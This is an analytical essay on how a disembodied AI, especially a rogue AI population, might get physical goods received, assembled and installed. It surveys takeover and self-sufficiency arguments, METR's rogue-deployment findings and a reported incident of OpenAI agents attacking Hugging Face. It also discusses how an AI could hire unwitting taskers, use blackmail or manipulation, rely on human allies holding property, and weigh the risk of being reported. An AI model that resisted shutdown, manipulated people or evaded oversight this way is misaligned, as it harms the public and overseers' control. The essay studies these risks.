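# How an AI without a body could receive and handle physical goods

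## What it takes to receive and handle a parcel

An AI system that runs on a server can compare products, fill in an order form and pay online, much as a person does. When the parcel arrives, a person or machine has to take it in, open it and do something with the contents. A disembodied agent, meaning an AI system that acts only through software, messages and payments, can do none of this itself. Logistics firms use "last mile" for the final leg of a delivery, up to the customer's door. The last-mile gap begins at that door and covers the steps requiring physical presence between a parcel's arrival and the use of its contents.

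An AI purchasing agent that works for a company has little trouble receiving and handling goods, because the company has a loading dock and staff. The lack of a body does matter for a rogue AI population, meaning many copies of an AI system running outside the control of any developer or owner. If such a population had money and internet access and wanted something done in the physical world, how much would having no body limit it?

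### The scenario, and how close agents are to it

Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term "sovereign agents" for AI systems that pursue their own survival without human oversight. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news account of his report, such agents could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to shut them down. An agent might pursue survival because someone told it to, because its task never ends, or because it concluded that surviving was the best way to finish its task. Hayum points to Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself and reproduce without human help. He adds that agents' abilities were limited then and have since advanced considerably.

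Most of the harm in these scenarios is done over computer networks. Hayum worries about cyberattacks on civilians, critical infrastructure and national-security systems. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each with different participants, who had to advise the US President during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure were behind it. The exercise tests how officials might respond and is not evidence that agents could spread so far, but it shows that a rogue population could, in theory, be dangerous without receiving a parcel.

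Physical reach would also matter because some goals can't be achieved online and because somebody has to replace computer parts when they fail. A population of AIs running on other people's machines can lose them whenever the owners notice. It would be harder to find and cut off if it could set up its own equipment in places it chose.

However, other people already do the physical work behind much of what an agent needs to keep itself running. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* takes its definition of self-sovereignty from a March paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. Under that definition, an agent must earn revenue, hold the funds in a wallet whose keys it controls, buy its own computing power and replicate. None of this requires the agent to handle physical objects. When it rents a server, the data centre's technicians unpack and cable the hardware.

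METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, has come closest to measuring how well agents could operate on their own. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and a reason to start a minimal "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents operating on their own without any human's approval or knowledge. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

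METR found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) attributes the difference to feedback, because agents do well when they can make many small attempts and quickly see whether each one worked. This matters for parcels because feedback on physical goods is slow. A bracket with the wrong hole spacing looks fine on the product page, and the mistake shows only when somebody holds the bracket against a wall.

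Two trials described by 80,000 Hours show the weakness in practice. One gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, $5,000 and four days of internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing across four runs. In the other, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and then offered them for sale to customers, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. The shop had human staff, so these problems can't have come from a lack of people to do the physical work. An agent may fail at a physical project by ordering the wrong things, well before it reaches the last-mile gap.

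METR's assessment covers agents working inside companies in February and March 2026. They could inherit an employee's permissions, but the company could also switch them off. A rogue population outside would lack those permissions, and perhaps no single organisation could shut it down. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR's warning that the risk "could increase rapidly" without stronger alignment, security and monitoring.

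In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared channel during an internal evaluation, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ITWeb reports that Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but they went on attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them and the company began shutting the runs down. The agents were persistent, but the shutdown fits METR's view that a company could stop such agents once it was looking for them.

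The July agents earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing power. ITWeb argues that an agent could acquire all of this today, and treats earning money through online work as already demonstrated. The trial with $5,000 suggests that this is harder to do reliably. This report therefore assumes a rogue population with money to spend in order to ask what would happen next.

### The steps of a delivery

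A weather sensor is a harmless example. Its parts are a small circuit board, a temperature and humidity probe, a battery, a weatherproof case and a mounting bracket, which different sellers ship. Somebody has to assemble them and mount the finished sensor on a roof, where it sends its readings over a mobile network. The project is legal and ordinary, but it requires manual skill and a visit to a specific place.

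The table breaks a delivery into its parts. "Service" means a business that does the step for customers as a matter of routine.

| Step | What it involves | Software, service or body? |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A place to which the carrier will deliver | Software can enter it; a service can supply it |
| Consignee | The person or firm named as recipient | Software can fill in the field; a real person or firm has to take the role |
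| Account or legal person | Someone who can owe money, own goods and sign contracts | Software can operate the account; a human or a company has to stand behind it |
| Acceptance | Taking the parcel from the carrier | A service can supply it, with staff or a locker |
| Custody | Keeping possession of the goods, with or without owning them | A service can supply it |
| Opening and inspection | Unpacking, counting, checking for damage or wrong parts | A body; services cover simple checks, and software can judge photographs |
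| Physical work | Assembling, installing, repairing | A body, human or robotic; services cover standard jobs |
| Onward dispatch | Repacking if necessary, labelling, returning the goods to a carrier | Software can buy the label; a service can do the rest |

An address for the sensor is easy to get, because firms rent out addresses and accept post for customers, though they may want proof of identity first. The name on the label has to be one for which that address accepts parcels. The task also requires a legal person, because software can't own a circuit board, be liable for an unpaid bill or sign an agreement with the owner of the roof. A better robot would not help with this requirement, which a company with no robots could easily meet.

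The parts then arrive on different days from different sellers, so whoever accepts them has to keep them together. Like the earlier steps, this doesn't require knowing what a weather sensor is. Each arrival is a hand-off, a point at which goods pass from one holder to the next. Goods tend to go missing at hand-offs, and records accumulate there.

Once the boxes are open, somebody has to notice that the case has a hairline crack, or that the probe's plug doesn't match the socket on the board. An agent can help a lot if the person at the bench sends photographs, and it may know more about connectors than that person does. But it still depends on them to turn the part over and photograph the right side.

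The sensor has to be assembled and mounted. Assembly can happen anywhere, so the agent can send the parts to anyone who has a screwdriver and is willing to do the work. Mounting has to happen on one particular roof, which makes it an on-site task: paid work that requires a person to be at a given place. Hiring someone for it raises the question of whether people will take instructions and money from an AI agent.

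Onward dispatch comes between the two jobs, because the finished sensor has to get from the bench to the house. Delivery to the house has the same requirements as the first delivery, but with a different address, consignee and person to take the parcel in. Projects that the buyer sees as one delivery often involve several.

Nearly every step in the table from acceptance onward involves a body somewhere. Even an unattended locker needs a courier to fill it and someone to empty it. The steps differ in whether the body comes with a service that strangers can buy at a standard price, or whether the agent has to find a particular person and explain what it wants.

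### Receiving and handling

A box on a warehouse shelf has arrived in the sense that the warehouse has accepted it, has custody of it and can send it on. The weather sensor's parts have moved from the sellers' warehouses, but no one has started assembling them or installing them on the roof.

Receiving means accepting a closed box, keeping it and sending it on. Handling starts when somebody opens it. The two scale up very differently. A firm that receives parcels only needs to know their size, their weight and whose they are. It can treat a box of circuit boards the same way as a box of socks, so receiving is cheap and easy to buy. Handling requires knowledge of the particular thing in the box. Somebody has to write instructions, somebody else has to follow them, and a person holding the part has to report when a step goes wrong.

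We can therefore infer little about handling from evidence about receiving. If a forwarding firm accepts a thousand parcels for a customer it has never met, we know that a distant buyer can have goods received and stored, but not whether anyone would build and mount the sensor.

A warehouse that opens a carton, counts the contents and puts them into smaller boxes is a borderline case, because it does some handling, but of a kind that hardly varies from product to product. Sometimes an agent only needs someone to receive the parcel. If it sends a finished rain gauge to a keen gardener who asked for one, the gardener will unpack it and set it up on the lawn without being paid. The gap between receiving and handling depends on how much the recipient already wants to do the handling, and it is widest when only the agent cares about the result.

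### Barriers that prevent and barriers that cost

People who say that a disembodied agent "can't" do something physical may mean either of two things. A barrier may prevent the action no matter how much the agent spends or how often it tries. Or the barrier may allow the action but make it more expensive, slower, or more likely to expose the agent by leaving a record or witness that could lead an investigator back to it. A rough test is to imagine the agent with more money, time and attempts. If it could then do the job, the barrier is of the second kind.

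Whether an obstacle prevents a project depends on how narrowly the goal is described. Suppose the owner of a building refuses to have a sensor on the roof. The refusal prevents a project that needs that particular roof, but if any roof in the same town would do, it only adds an afternoon of writing to other owners. Obstacles that look absolute on their own often just mean more work when there is another way to reach the goal, so a claim that something prevents a project has to rule out the alternatives as well.

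Small chances of failure at each step can also add up. If each of n steps works with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability pⁿ. With invented figures, eight steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that can start again would need a little over two attempts on average, which is a nuisance when installing one weather sensor. The cost of repeated attempts might prevent the project altogether if the agent has a small budget, or if the plan calls for sensors on a thousand roofs with a separate visit to each.

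Spending money on a second order replaces a cracked case, but the added hand-offs increase the risk of exposure, and the new order doesn't withdraw an earlier report. If each hand-off carries a probability q that somebody notices something odd and reports it, the chance of getting through n hand-offs unreported is (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, again an invented figure, the chance for a hundred hand-offs is about 37%.

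The formula assumes that somebody is paying attention. Warehouse staff have little reason to examine another box closely, and people are unlikely to report a weather sensor. The true value of q may be close to zero for ordinary goods in closed boxes and much higher when a stranger asks someone to climb onto a roof.

How much exposure matters also depends on what the agent has to lose. An agent acting openly for a known owner loses nothing when a courier keeps a delivery record. A rogue AI population that survives only while nobody is looking for it may decide against a purchase it could have completed, because the purchase would leave records. For people trying to shut such a population down, a barrier that only delays purchases and leaves records could be nearly as useful as one that prevents them, provided somebody reads the records in time.

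## The case that lacking a body is a small obstacle

People who hold this view accept that somebody has to open the parcel. They think an AI system with money and an internet connection could hire people to do it, as companies and households already hire strangers for physical work. Closing the last-mile gap would then add to the cost of whatever the AI was doing.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

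Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later essays. The AI he describes can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer, but there are a very large number of copies of it. He thinks the danger doesn't require an AI vastly more intelligent than people, which earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined.

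Karnofsky gets the number from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. If training the system takes about 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computers that did the training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware, so their number might grow into the billions.

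Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. We would worry about those humans even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth, so he thinks we should worry about a large population of disembodied AIs too.

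Karnofsky's analogy is useful because it separates the lack of a body from other reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous. Anyone who would fear the people on the other planet can't dismiss the AIs just because they lack bodies. But most of the fear comes from the population's size and skill, both of which Karnofsky assumes. One skilled person on that planet with an email account and some savings would be much less alarming.

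The analogy makes the AIs' position look easier than it is in one respect, because the people on the other planet would also have workshops. Before paying someone here to assemble a weather sensor, they could build one at home, discover that the probe's plug doesn't fit and correct the instructions. An AI without a body would have to learn this from a simulation or from the person assembling the sensor.

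Karnofsky discusses one physical need at greatest length, which is a safe place for the AIs to run. People can shut the AIs down if their servers are in a few known places, so he expects hostile AIs to look for one or more "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and later factories. Human allies would rent the servers and acquire the property with money and inventions supplied by the AIs. Because the site would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. He adds that AIs could make some purchases without an ally, by digitally signing an agreement and wiring the money to someone willing to deal with them.

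Karnofsky thinks something similar could happen even if humans had created few AIs. A single system that got free might recruit a handful of people and earn enough to rent more computing power, and from outside this could look like a trading business. He calls all of this "necessarily speculative". His broader claim is that so many capable AIs would find some route, and he doesn't commit to a particular one.

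### Paying, tricking and asking

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers if it can talk to users or reach the wider internet. It could pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them or just ask, and they compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. In an older scenario of Yudkowsky's, an AI orders materials by post and finds someone to combine them who doesn't know what they are for.

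Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about asking by citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that tended to flatter its users. When OpenAI switched it off, many users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. The model had not been trying to win supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine what a smart AI could do if it tried. They also mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

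These cases show that software can win people's affection and get them to leave the house. A rogue AI population made of copies of a well-loved model might already have people it could ask for help. But complaining to OpenAI takes little effort, and the people who came for the parade expected to enjoy it. To get a weather sensor onto a roof, an agent needs somebody to carry a ladder and follow instructions for a project they may not care about.

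In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says the best argument that it wouldn't be dangerous is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing robots or build new ones, but he doubts they would need to, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. A footnote adds that AIs could manipulate "or simply pay" large numbers of humans.

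The case that lacking a body is a small obstacle rests on how commerce already works. Someone who orders a sofa online doesn't need to meet the people who build it, load it and carry it up the stairs. Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, but he says the response time of the physical world may still limit it. For example, running more copies would not make a courier arrive sooner.

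### Borrowed hands and senses

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, makes this argument about AI agents of the present and near future. He points out that an agent with payment details and a login can hire people through freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, and that a newer site, RentAHuman, is meant for AI agents hiring people. These people, whom he calls "taskers", can do physical things for the agent, such as driving a car, moving objects or meeting someone face to face.

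The agent also gains the person's senses. In Krook's example, an agent asks a courier whether some food smells bad before the delivery goes ahead. With the weather sensor, the agent can learn from the person that a bracket feels loose. Krook says that much of the earlier research presumed AI could not do physical tasks or would need advanced robots for them, whereas relatively simple agents can now do them through people.

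The person hired may lack the skill for the job, but an AI could guide them. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, describes workers carrying phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow what they are doing and advise them as they work. The AI also coordinates many people on complicated projects and changes the plan as their work comes in. Forethought expects this stage to come before fully automated factories because it requires better AI thinking but no progress in robotics.

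Forethought roughly estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate assumes that average workers and firms come closer to the best ones, and that many office workers move into manual jobs. The figure is uncertain and describes a whole economy of willing workers directed by very advanced AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much a rogue AI population could get done. The more relevant point here is that AI direction lets less skilled people do skilled work. An agent that can see the workbench and explain each step can hire almost anybody with steady hands instead of having to find an electronics technician.

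Krook is mainly interested in what happens when the work turns out to be part of a crime. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to register a company and organise meetings, and they may not know the scheme is illegal.

In UK law, an "innocent agent" is someone who is used by another person to commit a crime without knowing it. The helper usually lacks the criminal intent that a conviction requires, so the law treats the person who arranged the act as the one who committed it. It can't do the same when an AI made the arrangements, because it doesn't recognise an AI as a person who can form an intent. If the user didn't ask for a crime and the developer didn't foresee one, there may be nobody to convict.

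In each of five scenarios, Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would be liable. He finds clear liability in one of the 20 cases, where the user sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. In nine, the party isn't liable. Five of those nine are the AI agent, which no court could convict in any scenario, so the count overstates the gap in liability. The tasker's liability depends on knowledge in all five scenarios.

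Ignorance does not always protect the tasker either. Krook notes that people who suspect a crime and avoid asking about it may count as wilfully ignorant, which can be enough for criminal intent. Courts might also expect people to take reasonable care when they accept work from an AI agent, particularly once the risks are widely known. Krook proposes making taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

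A helper's lack of criminal intent doesn't matter when the job is legal, as installing a weather sensor is. In other cases, the main effect is that the helper has less reason to ask what the job is for if the answer can't get them prosecuted. The agent can still be exposed, because a helper who is protected from conviction can remember the job and show the messages to the police. Krook observes that when nobody can identify the user, the helper may be the only human investigators can find, which gives investigators a strong incentive to hold the helper responsible.

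### The argument step by step

The writers above differ in emphasis, but their arguments have a common core:

1. Money buys physical services. This is an empirical claim, and for ordinary customers it is plainly true.
2. Service firms and individuals accept customers they never meet. This is also empirical, and the answer may differ from one service to the next, since some ask for proof of identity and some people may not want to work for an AI.
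3. No single helper needs to know what the whole project is for. This is partly empirical, because it depends on the project. For a long project it also assumes an AI that can divide the work into pieces that make sense on their own, which may take far more capable AI than exists now.
4. So an AI doesn't need a body.

Helpers can often do a physical task without knowing its purpose. A fitter mounting a sensor has to know how heavy it is and which way the probe should face, but not who wants the readings or why. Tradespeople rarely ask why a customer wants a shelf. The claim is weaker when the object reveals its purpose, and whether the helper knows hardly matters when nobody would object to the purpose.

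The conclusion also depends on the agent being good at running the project, which the list leaves out. The agent must choose the right parts, write instructions that a stranger can follow and notice from a distance when something has gone wrong. Karnofsky and Amodei assume this ability, because their AIs match or exceed skilled humans. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say also concerns a smart or superintelligent AI. Krook is the exception, but even he expects agents to start with simple plans and move on to complicated operations as the technology develops.

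METR's findings and the troubles of the San Francisco shop suggest that running the project is the weak point for now. The argument is therefore strong today for a small job with a standard price, but for a project with many helpers it depends on whether the AI can manage the work. Lacking a body would probably be a small obstacle for an AI with the abilities Karnofsky describes, but anyone who argues this has already assumed most of what makes such an AI dangerous.

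"Doesn't need a body" has to mean a body of its own, since human bodies do the work at every stage. An ordinary customer can live with this dependence indefinitely. A population trying to overthrow humanity would be relying on the people it meant to defeat, at least until robots could replace them. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long that would take in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

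### Are crime bosses a good comparison?

Imprisoned leaders can direct people outside. *Inside Out*, Lessing's 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, covers prison gangs in California, El Salvador and São Paulo. In 1992 the Mexican Mafia, a Californian prison gang, imposed taxes on Latino street gangs in Los Angeles and banned drive-by shootings because they attracted too much police attention. In 2010 jailed gang leaders in El Salvador used threats against buses to shut down transport in the capital for three days. These cases prove the narrow claim that someone can exert power in places where they can't go.

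The leaders' power over gang members on the street came from their control of life in prison. Members expect to go to prison eventually, and they know that the leaders will control what happens to them there. A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro told Lessing that whatever people do outside, "on the inside you'll have to answer for it". Lessing's mathematical model of this relationship predicts that locking up more people can strengthen a gang's hold on the street, provided that the gang already controls life inside and that the police do a poor job of singling out those who obey it. He found those conditions in all three places, along with rising imprisonment and growing gang power.

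The jailed boss can't go out to find followers, but they expect to be jailed themselves someday, and the gang's members can hurt or protect them once they are inside. A disembodied AI agent has no place where it can do the same. It could threaten to publish someone's secrets, the blackmail Yudkowsky and Soares mention, but it would first have to find the secrets and convince the victim that it would carry out the threat.

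The gangs also had time to build organisations. Lessing describes shared symbols, written constitutions and administrative structures that outlast individual leaders. Gangs very often spread to a new prison through at least one prisoner who had lived under gang rule elsewhere, although Lessing calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Crime bosses who ran a business before their arrest would also have had a reputation and loyal associates. A new AI agent may have none of these advantages, and people won't have grown up hearing what happens to those who cross it.

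The best reply is that the crime boss has a harder job than the agent. Bosses need fear and loyalty because they ask people to break the law and keep quiet about it, and can't take disputes to court. A customer who wants a sensor mounted needs neither. Amodei's point about people acting for others they have never met applies here because the fitter wants to be paid, and a freelance platform can hold the money until the job is done. The agent could also build a reputation by paying promptly and collecting good reviews.

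I think this reply succeeds for ordinary work.

It does less for the allies in Karnofsky's scenario, who hold property for the AIs in their own names. An ally who had both the servers and legal title to them could keep them, and the AI could not sue. Regular payments would give the ally a reason to stay honest. So might a promise of good treatment once the AIs are in charge, which Karnofsky suggests, if the ally believed it. Both are weaker than the hold a prison gang has over someone who expects to be in its cell block next year.

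An AI could make up for people's weak loyalty to it by asking more of them. If, for illustration, one person in a thousand would agree to become an ally, and each decides independently, asking 3,000 people gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one ally. But if another one in a thousand would report the request, the chance of at least one report is also about 95%.

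## The case that physical work is a lasting barrier

People who hold this view accept that an AI agent could pay a fitter to install a weather sensor, but they doubt that many such purchases would add up to a large project that goes to plan, let alone to independence from people. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes this case most fully in his debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk.

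### The last one per cent

Lee's examples of physical work include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs are so spread out that the workers could never all live in one area. If an AI population needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. A robot might do 99% of the work, but Lee thinks a person would still have to be there for the 1% it can't do.

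Automation can remove most of the hours in a job without removing the need for someone to turn up. If a machine did 99% of an eight-hour rooftop installation, a person would still have to travel to the roof for the remaining five minutes or so of work, and a thousand roofs would still require a thousand visits.

Lee also expects businesses to leave the 1% to people on purpose. For most tasks, a simple machine is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid robot, as long as somebody carries the parts to it. Firms would therefore automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand that arrangement. A firm that can hire easily has little reason to mind relying on a person. A rogue AI population that took over the firm's machines would still need somebody to carry the parts.

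The argument is weaker if the AI buys goods and services from people instead of replacing them. The mine in Chile already has miners, and an agent that buys a circuit board benefits from their work without contacting them. Many towns also have someone who installs aerials and could install a weather sensor. The fact that physical work is spread across many places is a much smaller obstacle to hiring human workers than to replacing them.

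### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but find hard to write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

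Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and through trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that many suppliers further up the chain have less reason to automate than chip factories do. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate those suppliers' work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

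But trial and error in the physical world is slow. In replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee wrote that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Simulations rest on simplifying assumptions, which engineers have to check with physical tests. A supplier might also give the wrong specifications for a part, so the real rocket differs from the simulated one. One reader objected that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time by using what they learned from earlier buildings. The reader argued that an AI would need only a few tests and could run many of them at once.

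For a weather sensor, the reader is mostly right. An agent can find plenty of written advice on mounting a bracket, though it can't tell from that advice whether the seller packed the wrong one. It can also hire people who have the tacit knowledge it lacks, such as a roofer who can tell by feel whether old brickwork will hold a screw.

Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem when very few people have it. The agent would then have to find them and persuade them to help, and Lee doubts that it could gather what they know much faster than a person could. He adds that a company is likely to notice if a stranger asks its employees oddly specific questions, and to tell them to stop answering.

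### What the forecasts measure

Lee and Cotra disagree about when AI could do without human labour altogether. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) describes a completely self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

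Cotra thinks the main thing holding robots back is their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee gives more weight to their bodies and to the cost of repairing them. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype that can do everything a person can to the hundred million or more affordable robots needed to replace people. Neither bases a forecast on a formal model. Lee says he relies on a strong intuition from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than he expected.

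The forecasts don't apply to receiving parcels, because self-sufficiency is far more demanding. A self-sufficient population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build the power stations to run them. It would also have to repair and eventually replace all of this equipment without outside help. Receiving a parcel takes a courier and a shelf, which already exist. Lee's median of 50 years is therefore not a prediction that AI agents will be unable to handle physical goods for that long.

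Cotra argues in the same post that an AI population would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would be killing the people it depended on. But she finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

### More intelligence, the same pair of hands

In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, published by the news site Transformer, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu argue that physical work limits what AI can do for an economy as a whole. They divide production into an intelligence part, which people or machines can do remotely, and a physical part, which must be done on site. The two parts are complements, meaning that production requires both and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

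Körding and Marinescu call the result "intelligence saturation". Körding's example in Penn Today is restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person could probably do it faster, but moving the books by hand takes a certain minimum time. Similarly, a smarter agent might choose the right bracket the first time and save the fitter a second visit, but the fitter would still have to climb the ladder.

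Their working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), puts the argument into a standard economic formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is the output of physical work and I is the output of intelligence work. The weight on physical work is τ, and ρ describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, and I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, leaving only the physical term. If P stays fixed, Y cannot exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P.

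Körding and Marinescu use ρ = −0.67 and τ = 0.2 as their baseline. If P and I both start at 1, so does Y. If P then stays at 1, ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 4.4 and a hundred times as much raises it to nearly 9, but no amount raises it above about 11.

Extra intelligence can still achieve a lot before its effect saturates, since the ceiling is an elevenfold increase. That is close to Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI direction, but neither figure was measured. Körding and Marinescu chose τ for illustration, and across the values they try, the ceiling ranges from about 5 to 30. They had no direct estimate of ρ either, so they borrowed one from research on how easily labour and machinery replace each other in American manufacturing. If ρ were positive, there would be no ceiling.

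They also collect historical evidence. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year, and computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak. A study of Danish workers found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time. Saturation could explain these findings, but so could other factors. Scientists may have already made the easiest discoveries, and the chatbots in the study were much weaker than today's AI agents.

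Cotra agrees that people and machines are complements for now. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she estimates that harvests would fall by well over 90% without modern machines and by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can barely keep a sector going by themselves. She and Lee disagree about how soon AI will reach that point in physical industries.

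A commenter on the Transformer article objected that intelligence could design robots and the factories to build them, so P would not stay fixed. The working paper considers robots but assumes that they will improve much more slowly than AI. Even without robots, P is not fixed for a single agent, because the agent can hire another fitter. The whole economy can't do this, because it has only so many fitters.

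The ceiling would therefore matter most to a rogue AI population large enough to strain the supply of workers. But Körding and Marinescu's model predicts that people will move into physical jobs as AI takes over office work, which would give such a population more people to hire.

### Suspicious neighbours and dishonest helpers

In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, Lee also replied to Karnofsky's argument that disembodied AIs could defeat humanity. He grants the AIs a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, then asks how they would build an army. A large factory requires a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. If the AIs built on a remote island instead, they would have no port or airport, and the American government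 would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops would be easier to hide, but Lee thinks they couldn't produce the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

This is a good argument against secret armies, an example Lee chose because Karnofsky had raised it. Karnofsky's scenario includes human allies, who could attend the meeting with the officials, though they might still struggle to explain a very large factory. The argument is weaker for smaller, more ordinary projects. A rented workshop where two people assemble weather sensors would be much easier to explain.

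Adam Elkus is more worried about the human helpers. In his 2023 *New Atlantis* essay "AI Can't Beat Stupid", he observes that stories of AI takeover treat human greed and foolishness as weaknesses a machine can exploit, but leave out that they also ruin plans. A planner without a body depends entirely on what other people do and report. Elkus compares this to the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned in isolation, using reports that matched what he wanted to hear. He also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to push up the prices set by the companies' software.

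An agent buying a weather sensor could easily have the same problem. The installer might leave the sensor on a windowsill, send a photograph of somebody else's roof and collect the fee. The agent could catch this by comparing the readings with those from nearby weather stations, because a sensor on a sunny windowsill will record higher afternoon temperatures. Work that leaves no such evidence, such as checking spare parts for rust, would be harder to verify. Human customers face this problem too, and they manage it by withholding payment or sending someone else to look. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

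The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether intelligence gives an AI this kind of power. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that humans are powerful because they use tools, and that being very capable is different from having power. On this view, even a very intelligent AI without a body has little power until somebody gives it access to tools. The obvious reply is that money buys this access. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they say that their account of how people and AI will divide work does not apply to superintelligence of that kind. They are therefore disputing the idea of the AI that Karnofsky and Amodei imagine more than explaining what would stop it.

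Narayanan also reports, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has empirically tested the saying that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for AI, and the other way round, and that it can't predict which problems will be hard for AI. The paradox is a popular argument for the sceptical side because it seems to imply that assembling and installing things will stay out of reach for a long time. People who think physical work is a lasting barrier need evidence about the work itself, which Lee at least tries to supply.

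### How many people, and would they take orders?

Cotra proposes a milestone that is weaker than self-sufficiency and falls between the two views. She asks how many people a given AI population would need to survive, and how skilled those people would have to be, rather than when AIs could survive without anyone. In her example, a thousand unskilled people wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do, while millions of robots do most of the physical work.

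Lee agrees that something like this would be possible a decade or longer before robots could replace people affordably. He expects that an AI could at some point make all the high-level decisions for a society, with people carrying out its instructions. But because the leftover tasks are so varied and spread out, he thinks the AI would need far more than thousands of people, and at one point he suggests tens of millions. He also doubts that people would put up with the arrangement, and hopes they wouldn't.

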